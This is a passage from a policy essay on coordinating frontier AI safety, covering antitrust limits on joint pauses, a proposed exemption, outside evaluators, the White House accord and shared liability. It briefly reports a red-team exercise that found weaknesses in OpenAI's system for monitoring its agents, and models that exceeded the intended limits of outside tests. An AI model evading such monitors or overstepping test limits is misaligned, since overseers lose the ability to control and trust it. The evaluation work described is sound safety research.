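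A cap on the pace of training directly limits how fast every participant improves its products. The companies could argue that training is not itself output, because their existing models would stay on sale. That might persuade a court to weigh the cap's effects, but authorities have treated agreements to hold back innovation as violations even when nobody fixed a price. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. AI developers would have a better motive than those carmakers and the German ones, which were holding back a cleaner product, but motive alone would probably not make their agreement lawful.

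Felstead applies this to Alaga and Schuett's four pause designs. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because it involves no agreement, while a formal pausing agreement is the riskiest design. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's output. He also points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work help a plaintiff prove that the firms had an agreement.

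Companies can't solve this by putting nothing in writing, because courts can infer an agreement from an exchange of assurances. Anthropic can adopt a 14-day wait on its own, and OpenAI can read about it and do the same. But if each privately assured the other that it would wait, a court could treat that as an agreement. The interlocking conditional promises that Schwenkenbecher recommends are the best at overcoming mistrust between firms, but they also create the most legal risk because they would be particularly good evidence of an agreement.

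### The lawful routes

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Miller, argues that AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. One option is for companies to describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out. The department may reply with a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, gives advisory opinions, and the European Commission can issue guidance letters on new questions. These answers can take months, though in 2020 the American agencies promised to answer some requests about pandemic work within seven days. A favourable letter doesn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

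General guidance would help firms that have no specific plan yet. The two American agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead reports that they have since opened a joint public inquiry into new ones, and that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. He wants new guidelines to explain when a court should weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it automatically.

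The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some collaborations. It requires courts to weigh the effects of a joint research venture, and participants that notify the agencies in time face single instead of triple damages. Four developers could use the Act to build a shared laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, but not to cap their own training, because it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict participants' other research. In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies taking part in them.

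A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September, so a firm relying on it has to check that it is still in force. The law would be better suited to warnings that AI agents are using stolen login credentials than to warnings that a model deceives its testers.

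The government can also require the action. Felstead writes that if a statute obliged developers to stop at specified capability levels, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. He calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

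Encouragement from officials doesn't exempt an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies had no immunity just because officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House accord of September 2026 therefore doesn't by itself protect companies that later agree to slow AI development. The Defense Production Act might. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Using the Act for an AI slowdown would be new, but it would put a public official in charge of the terms.

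### The exemption in the defence bill

In the summer of 2026, members of both parties tried to create a new exemption through the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Bob Latta drafted an amendment for the House in June, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a close match in the Senate on 13 July (amendment 6561, Congressional Record, 2026).

The amendment would protect companies that exchange information or help each other with serious AI security risks, including AI assistance with weapons, loss of human control, and dangerous self-improvement. It would also protect companies that coordinate to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, provided that they first tell the attorney general in writing which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and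 that any other purpose was insubstantial.

The second part would cover almost any pause or training cap, and it has weak public safeguards. Companies would have to notify the attorney general, but they wouldn't need approval or have to wait for an answer. The protection for exchanging information expressly doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but the text doesn't repeat this limit for coordinated delays. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which contains Latta's version, is somewhat stricter. It would also require notice to the FTC, and either agency could ask a court to stop companies that acted in bad faith. But it would keep the notices from the public, so customers might never learn why every developer had delayed its next model.

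The bill's sponsors emphasised foreign threats more than slowing AI development. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and the copying of American models by distillation. This may have made the bill easier to support, but a coordinated limit on American training is a much larger change than a joint defence against copying.

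The Senate set the amendment aside for possible consideration. On 23 July it withdrew the motion to begin debate on the defence bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026), so the amendment got no floor vote at that point. The sponsors introduced the exemption as a separate bill the same day, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows that it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations on the legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and its announcement doesn't mention the exemption. Congress still had to pass that text, so AI companies could not yet rely on a new exemption, even if the negotiators had agreed to one.

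### The dispute over special protection

Sen. Adam Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google, the campaign group Encode AI and the AI Policy Network as supporters of the separate bill. Amodei also wanted government support for coordination where the law impedes it. An article in Just Security supports the bill, arguing that pressure to release stronger models leaves less time for safeguards and that legal uncertainty deters companies from dealing with this together. The article presents the bill as an extension of the 2015 law on cyber threats. That comparison works well for shared warnings but not for coordinated delays, because a company can share a warning about hackers without withholding anything from its customers.

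Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption weakens the broader claim that antitrust law is holding back safety. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about a joint pause, because a joint pause requires rivals to agree, while a company can do much other safety work alone.

Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose how safety talks should be structured until Washington provides "real leadership". Two Republican senators also commented on the idea on 15 September, and the headline of Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, strongly suggests that they opposed it.

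Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" in August and saw larger risks to competition in the supply of chips, power and construction. He spoke before the September argument over the exemption, but an official who thinks that competition between developers is working has an obvious reason to be wary of an agreement to reduce it. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the White House's separate talks with developers about voluntary safety standards for new releases.

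The antitrust specialists quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly preferred guidance to an antitrust exemption. One thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third objected to letting agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out and the agencies lack the expertise. That contributor still preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than an exemption when technology changes. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and doesn't say how many held each view, so the arguments are useful but don't show how widely specialists share them.

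The critics are right about broad immunity, but guidance probably can't make a binding cap on training legally safe, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could protect the exchange of safety data with a narrow exemption and leave any limit on pace to a public body. If Congress does let companies set such limits themselves, it should at least require official approval, a published summary and an expiry date.

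### A legal obstacle or an excuse

A company that cites antitrust law as an obstacle should be able to say which agreement it wants to make, with whom, and which part its lawyers consider risky. The law rarely prevents steps that a company can take without an agreement with rivals. For example, a developer can halt its own training run, report an incident, admit embedded evaluators, or publish its test results.

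If the step does require an agreement, a company with a real antitrust problem will usually have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, or looked for a narrower version that leaves out commercial plans. A company that has done neither in a year of public statements about cooperation probably has other reasons for not acting. If the agencies are slow to respond, the company can fairly postpone the agreement, but not its own safety work.

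A binding cap on training is the hardest case, and a company can reasonably refuse to sign one with its rivals under current law. But American companies may lawfully jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would restrict competition between them. A developer that says only antitrust law prevents it from slowing down with its rivals can therefore publicly support a statute requiring them all to slow down. If it opposes every such statute, antitrust law is not its main reason for not slowing down.

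## Giving tasks to regulators, evaluators and industry bodies

A statute or voluntary pact that slowed every developer down would need people to apply it. That work includes four tasks a developer should not do for itself: deciding whether a rule covers it, judging whether its safety case is good enough, verifying that it has paused, and punishing it for a breach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers have to write their own because they know their models best. But a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to find its own argument convincing, and its rivals have little reason to trust its verdict even when it is honest.

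Outside bodies, like firms, can be unable to do their part. Because they don't run the training, the questions to ask about them are slightly different from those for a developer. They include whether the body can compel a company to act, whether it has the money and skilled staff, whether it can see the model and the records, and whether it depends on the company it is judging.

### What each body can do

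| Body | Power over developers | Money and staff | Access | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can restrict or recall them in the EU and impose fines | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on frontier models | By legal right | The European Commission |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None of its own | Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024 | By agreement | The Commerce Department |
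| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement | The British government |
| California's agencies | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Emergency officials receive the reports | Written reports | The state government |
| New York's new office | Can make rules; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Part of the Department of Financial Services | Written filings, from January 2027 | The state government |
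| METR | None | About $71 million in commitments, raised in six months of 2026 | By invitation | Donors, and developers' goodwill |
| Frontier Model Forum | Can set conditions for membership | Members' fees | Whatever members share | Its members |

Only the EU AI Office has both a legal right to examine models and the power to enforce it. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. But the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and they concern models on the European market, so it could have a dangerous model withdrawn from sale in Europe but probably could not halt a training run in the United States.

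CAISI can examine more of the leading American models but can't act on what it finds. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government access to new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes this as a policy shift for an administration that had left the industry alone. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* says CAISI leads the evaluations. In August, the White House finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models but would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish it. Companies that weren't briefed on the framework might therefore have to decide whether to join without having read it. Outsiders also can't judge whether a model passed a review if they don't know what the review required.

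Money also limits what CAISI can do. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that salary, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computers. The UK institute has had several times as much money and has recruited researchers from leading AI companies, so a government can hire people with the skills if it pays enough. The UK institute's staff could probably judge a safety case better than any regulator, but they have no authority to reject one.

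California and New York can punish a large developer that publishes no safety framework or breaks its own, but neither state's law lets officials reject a framework for being too weak. New York's office has the advantage that its parent department has long supervised banks and insurers.

Evaluators also have to keep up with the models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Testing an agent that can use a computer for hours takes far more engineering, and the tests can go wrong. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners, and the UK institute had an incident in July. METR also reported two attacks on its systems in 2026. The attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed its infrastructure in the other, though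 METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets, or tests a model with its safeguards lowered, needs security about as good as the developer's.

Industry associations are useful for writing tests and passing on warnings, but they can't be relied on to punish the members that finance them. Those that do discipline their members usually have the backing of a public authority, which the Frontier Model Forum lacks. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a federal regulator can close a plant that ignores the institute's advice. Most American stockbrokers must belong to a private body that can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that body's rules.

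Regulators are well suited to deciding which firms are covered, because this takes records and authority more than research skill. Judging a safety case takes both skill and authority, so evaluators should examine the case and a regulator should accept or reject it. Regulators and courts should punish breaches. Nobody is ready to verify a pause, because that takes the same right of entry at every participating company. European regulators' powers cover only models on the market, CAISI needs the developers' consent, and METR needs an invitation from the company.

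### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside evaluators see mainly what a company sends them. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and people at Anthropic chose what to share in each case. Embedded evaluators have access close to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and speak to staff directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

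That announcement came on 18 September, six days after Amodei promised to admit such evaluators. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, compared with the $10 million Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor for 2024.

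On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

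*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR relies on donors and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would train on Claude, Anthropic's model. A finding that Claude is unsafe could damage Accenture's sales, so METR looks more independent.

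Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A company needs some right of this kind because a report could otherwise reveal its trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. The right is compatible with METR's independence only if METR can tell readers when a redaction affects a conclusion. These terms are still better than those for METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published post.

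OpenAI has shown less since Altman said it would follow Anthropic. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found weaknesses, so such exercises are plainly worth doing. But a three-week test of one system doesn't give outsiders a continuing view of how a company trains its models.

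Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The two arrangements have less in common than the comparison suggests.

| | Resident examiners at a large American bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason they are there | The regulator has a legal right to enter | Anthropic invited them |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees to the regulator | Donors |
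| What they can order | The regulator can demand changes, fine the bank and remove managers | Nothing |
| What they publish | Almost nothing, because their findings are confidential | Risk assessments, with some redactions |
| Moving to the company they examined | Senior examiners must wait a year | No law prevents it |

Karpf objects that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. The objection is sound, but legal power isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors didn't know about the findings, which banking regulators keep secret partly because bad news can start a bank run. AI companies don't face that danger in the same form, so a law on embedded evaluators could give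 evaluators the same right of entry as bank examiners without the same secrecy.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too little independence, staff and authority for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Six people also can't follow everything at a company of Anthropic's size. They can still report what they see, which is more than outsiders had before, but Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic also concedes that there are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

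### The White House Accord and its missing enforcer

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside checks to more companies in a much looser form. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. The chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang) also signed. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not parties to it. "Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new official term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out nearly all of its terms, under which each company promises four layers of checks:

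1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

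The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

All four layers ultimately answer to the company. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. The companies did not promise to publish the findings, send them to the government or stop anything because of them. The auditor also checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

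The companies added deadlines when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there is a fixed standard to audit against. The companies promised only to "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

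On the day tech firms signed the accord, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also ordered a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force can draw attention and set deadlines, but the accord gives it no way to penalize a company that misses one. Warner's blocked bill would at least have created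 a permanent board.

One of its members has a possible means of enforcement. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. A company that announced it had an independent auditor when it had none would be taking a real legal risk. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company whose auditor was merely lenient, because the promise is vague. The accord is therefore useful mainly as a baseline, since six rivals have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, and a legislator can remind them of that.

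### Florida's attempt to stop one company

Florida took a more direct route when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Such an order would restrict a single named firm, without an industry-wide threshold or an agreement between rivals.

Unlike the accord, a court can compel OpenAI to produce internal records, hear witnesses under oath, and punish disobedience as contempt. OpenAI is clearly able to comply, since it controls its own training and has paused it before. The order would let the company resume training once it had the safeguards, which makes it closer to a licence requirement than to a pause.

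The order would be hard to word because a judge can't fairly punish a company for breaking an order it could not understand. It would have to define "new model" and specify who counts as independent and which safeguards are enough. Few judges could answer those questions, though a court can appoint an expert to advise it or to monitor compliance. OpenAI would probably also argue that a Florida court should not govern research in other states.

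Even a well-drafted court order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic, Google and other developers free to continue. That is acceptable if the order is meant to make OpenAI fix particular failures, because a firm that has caused harm can owe more than one that hasn't. But stopping one firm in order to slow frontier AI development mostly benefits its closest rival, so litigation is much better suited to punishing a breach than to slowing an industry.

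### Who should decide

Karpf argues against leaving these decisions to company heads. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also expects money to undermine evaluators' independence. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees working beside them will eventually apply for jobs there, he says, and the money to match those salaries will come from backers with a stake in Anthropic. He compares this to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal.

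The best defence of the companies is that voluntary checks already exist, while a federal law doesn't. METR's people found real weaknesses at two companies while Congress was still arguing. METR's fundraising also partly addresses the point about pay, since $71 million would cover about 177 salaries of $400,000 for a year. It doesn't address the revolving door, but a waiting period like the one for bank examiners would be a simple remedy. The history of auditing supports Karpf on the main question, however. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audited, rather than relying on auditors to reform themselves.

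Karpf is less fair in describing Amodei as trusting the industry to regulate itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for binding law modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. In November, Amodei added embedded evaluators and limits on pace, including his waiting period, to an outline for legislation. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start" when he signed it.

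An administration that disliked a company could declare its models unsafe and block their release for political reasons, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism. The obvious protections would be published criteria, a written decision and a quick appeal to a court. The FAA is also a flawed model, because a legal duty to test gives little protection if the regulator hands the judgement back to the manufacturer. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

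David Sacks objects to such laws altogether. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is what normally happens, because a few firms gain a great deal from favourable rules while the cost to everyone else is spread too thinly to provoke resistance. Sacks's worry has some basis here, because a start-up could not comply with a law that required every developer to pay for embedded evaluators on the scale of Anthropic's deal with Accenture.

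Karpf and Sacks suspect Anthropic of much the same thing, but Karpf wants a public authority that the companies don't control, while Sacks wants the companies to take responsibility themselves. Basu reports that after the accord was signed, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But if the danger is that large firms will write rules to suit themselves, the accord does little to prevent it, because it lets six large firms choose their own standards and auditors. A better way to guard against capture is to check which firms couldn't afford to comply with each proposed rule and who would write the tests. Paying evaluators from a common fund and letting small developers and outside researchers challenge the standards would remove most of the advantage that Sacks fears. He would still be right that an established company's support for a rule is no evidence that the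 rule is good.

The last worry is that governments lack the skill to decide. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He suggests that the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators instead of doing all the testing itself. Officials would then need to know enough to tell a good evaluator from a bad one, which is easier than matching the expertise of OpenAI's researchers. Courts and drug regulators routinely make decisions based on expert evidence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let officials have a second team check the first team's results.

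How much officials' skill matters also depends on what happens when they are late. Under the American framework in which a developer may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, an understaffed agency lets models through without finishing its tests. If the law instead forbids release until somebody qualified has finished the tests, understaffing delays useful products, and the companies have a strong reason to press Congress for a larger agency budget. The first rule is reasonable for most models, but the second is safer for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a delayed model can still be approved later, while nobody can fully undo a release.

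## Dividing the costs and the liability

A rule that requires a model to be tested before release protects everyone, but the developer alone bears the cost of the delay. The firm best placed to act need not bear the whole cost, which can be divided according to contribution, benefit and ability to pay.

Anthropic is paying for its own six-week postponement of a training run. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). The $70 billion works out to about $8 billion every six weeks. Most of the chips it pays for can do other work during the delay, but if a fifth of them sat idle, the delay would waste about $1.6 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that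 the company had already returned to an operating loss that quarter. Its competitors pay nothing towards the delay and may win customers because of it.

Compensation could correct some of this. Suppose a developer withdraws a model for three months after finding a danger that other firms' models may share. It loses $3 billion in sales, $2 billion of which goes to its competitors. If a public fund collected that $2 billion from the competitors and paid it to the developer, the developer would lose only $1 billion and its competitors would gain nothing from its caution. In the payoff table in the first section, this would raise the payoff for holding back alone above 1 and lower the payoff for racing against a cautious rival below 4.

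Governments have compensated companies for shutdowns before. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion for closing their nuclear plants early. An AI developer has a weaker claim if it built the dangerous model itself, so a fund should cover only part of the loss, and only for a firm that reported the danger promptly and had not been careless. Competitors could not arrange these payments privately without legal risk, because paying a rival to stay out of the market is a textbook antitrust violation. Money also doesn't replace a lost lead, and a company that expects automated AI research to be worth trillions won't stop for $2 billion. Compensation therefore suits withdrawals and short delays better than a long halt in training.

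### When the firm at fault cannot pay

The damages from an accident can exceed everything the responsible firm owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and it has less reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it has. Today the victims bear the unpaid part, called the residual liability. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other frontier developers pay it. The proposal is modeled on the guaranty associations of American states, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

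Under the simplest version, the others pay only after the firm at fault has exhausted its own ability to pay. Each firm's share depends on how risky it is, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges American banks in a similar way. If *D* is the damage, *P* is what the firm at fault can pay and *r* is a firm's risk score, then firm *i* owes

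$$\text{bill}_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\,(D - P)$$

where the sum covers every participating firm except the one at fault.

Suppose Firm W's model causes $100 billion of damage and W can pay $40 billion. Three other firms, X, Y and Z, must pay the remaining $60 billion. If their risk shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, they pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. The other rows show the same accident under different measures of risk.

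| Measure of risk | Shares of X, Y and Z | X pays ($bn) | Y pays ($bn) | Z pays ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50, 30 and 20% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| AI revenue | 25, 60 and 15% | 15 | 36 | 9 |
| Equal mix of the two | 37.5, 45 and 17.5% | 22.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| Computing power, counted at half for X because auditors rate it safer | 33, 40 and 27% | 20 | 24 | 16 |

Y's bill doubles if the law bases it on revenue instead of computing power. In the last row, X saves $10 billion by being safer, which gives it a good reason to improve, but Y and Z pay more even though they have changed nothing. Legislators should settle the formula before any accident, because afterwards every firm will know which version saves it billions.

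The proposal's main attraction is that it gives rivals a reason to watch one another. Suppose W has a 1 percent chance each year of causing this accident, and a safety measure costing $400 million a year would halve that chance. W would save only $200 million a year on average, half of 1 percent of its $40 billion, so it won't buy the measure. But X, Y and Z would save $150 million, $90 million and $60 million. Together they could pay half the cost and still be $100 million better off. Each would like the other two to pay, so they would need to agree on what each contributes. Friedman expects firms in this position to share safety tools, agree on outside audits or insure one another through a jointly owned company, as many large American law firms do.

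Spreading a loss can also make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. The exhaustion rule limits this, since W still loses everything it can pay. But the rule might destroy the firm best placed to contain the damage, or send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous buyer. Friedman therefore considers lower triggers, such as a fixed sum. If the others stepped in after W had paid $20 billion, they would owe $80 billion, and W would avoid half of its own bill. Treating their payments as a loan that W must repay would restore most of its incentive to be careful.

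Dividing liability among firms matters only if a court first finds someone liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new AI rules, but that it is unsettled whether the developer or the user is liable for a rogue agent. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove negligence from records the company keeps private. The institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms. A strict liability rule of this kind would have to come before any rule for sharing damages, because firms that expect to win in court have little reason to fear owing a share.

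### The pool for nuclear accidents

American nuclear operators have shared liability for accidents for half a century. The current figures are in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

- **First tier.** The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, for an average of about $1.5 million a year.
- **Second tier.** If an accident costs more, every operator pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this comes to about $15 billion.
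- **Surcharge.** If that may not be enough, operators can owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

After that, Congress decides whether to provide further relief. The whole pool holds a little over $16 billion, so it would cover about a sixth of the damage in the example. Claims have never come close to that limit. The Three Mile Island accident cost the insurers about $71 million. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and later settled a class action by nearby residents.

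The nuclear pool is easier on its members than Friedman's proposal would be on AI companies. Operators know their maximum bill in advance and spread it over 95 reactors, whereas X, Y and Z would owe an average of $20 billion each, about 127 times the main charge for a reactor. Because the operators' bill is capped, victims of a very large accident depend on Congress for further compensation. The charge is also the same for well-run and badly run reactors, so it doesn't reward operators for being safer.

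The history of the pool raises doubts about mutual monitoring. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that although Congress added the second tier in 1975, operators set up an effective system for policing one another only after Three Mile Island. They did so partly because the accident frightened them and partly because they began paying premiums in advance to an insurer they owned together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It sells only to members of the institute that inspects the plants, and it uses the inspections to set its prices. Paying premiums every year apparently motivated operators more than the possibility of a future bill under the second tier.

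Trout also recounts how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, then abruptly settled under pressure from other operators when the case began to expose damaging facts about both companies. AI developers that shared liability would have a similar reason to keep one another's failures out of court, since a judgment against one could cost them all money. A shared liability law would therefore need independent incident investigations whose findings firms couldn't suppress by settling a lawsuit.

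### What insurers could add

Insurance can make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. But the insurer can also make the company more careful by inspecting it, charging more for bad practices and refusing cover. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the added care outweighs the added carelessness. This is most likely for rare catastrophes, which companies tend to neglect, and for insurers that specialise in one industry or are owned by their customers.

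Trout tested whether AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic's ability to pay was doubtful based on its finances in mid-2025, when it had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion.

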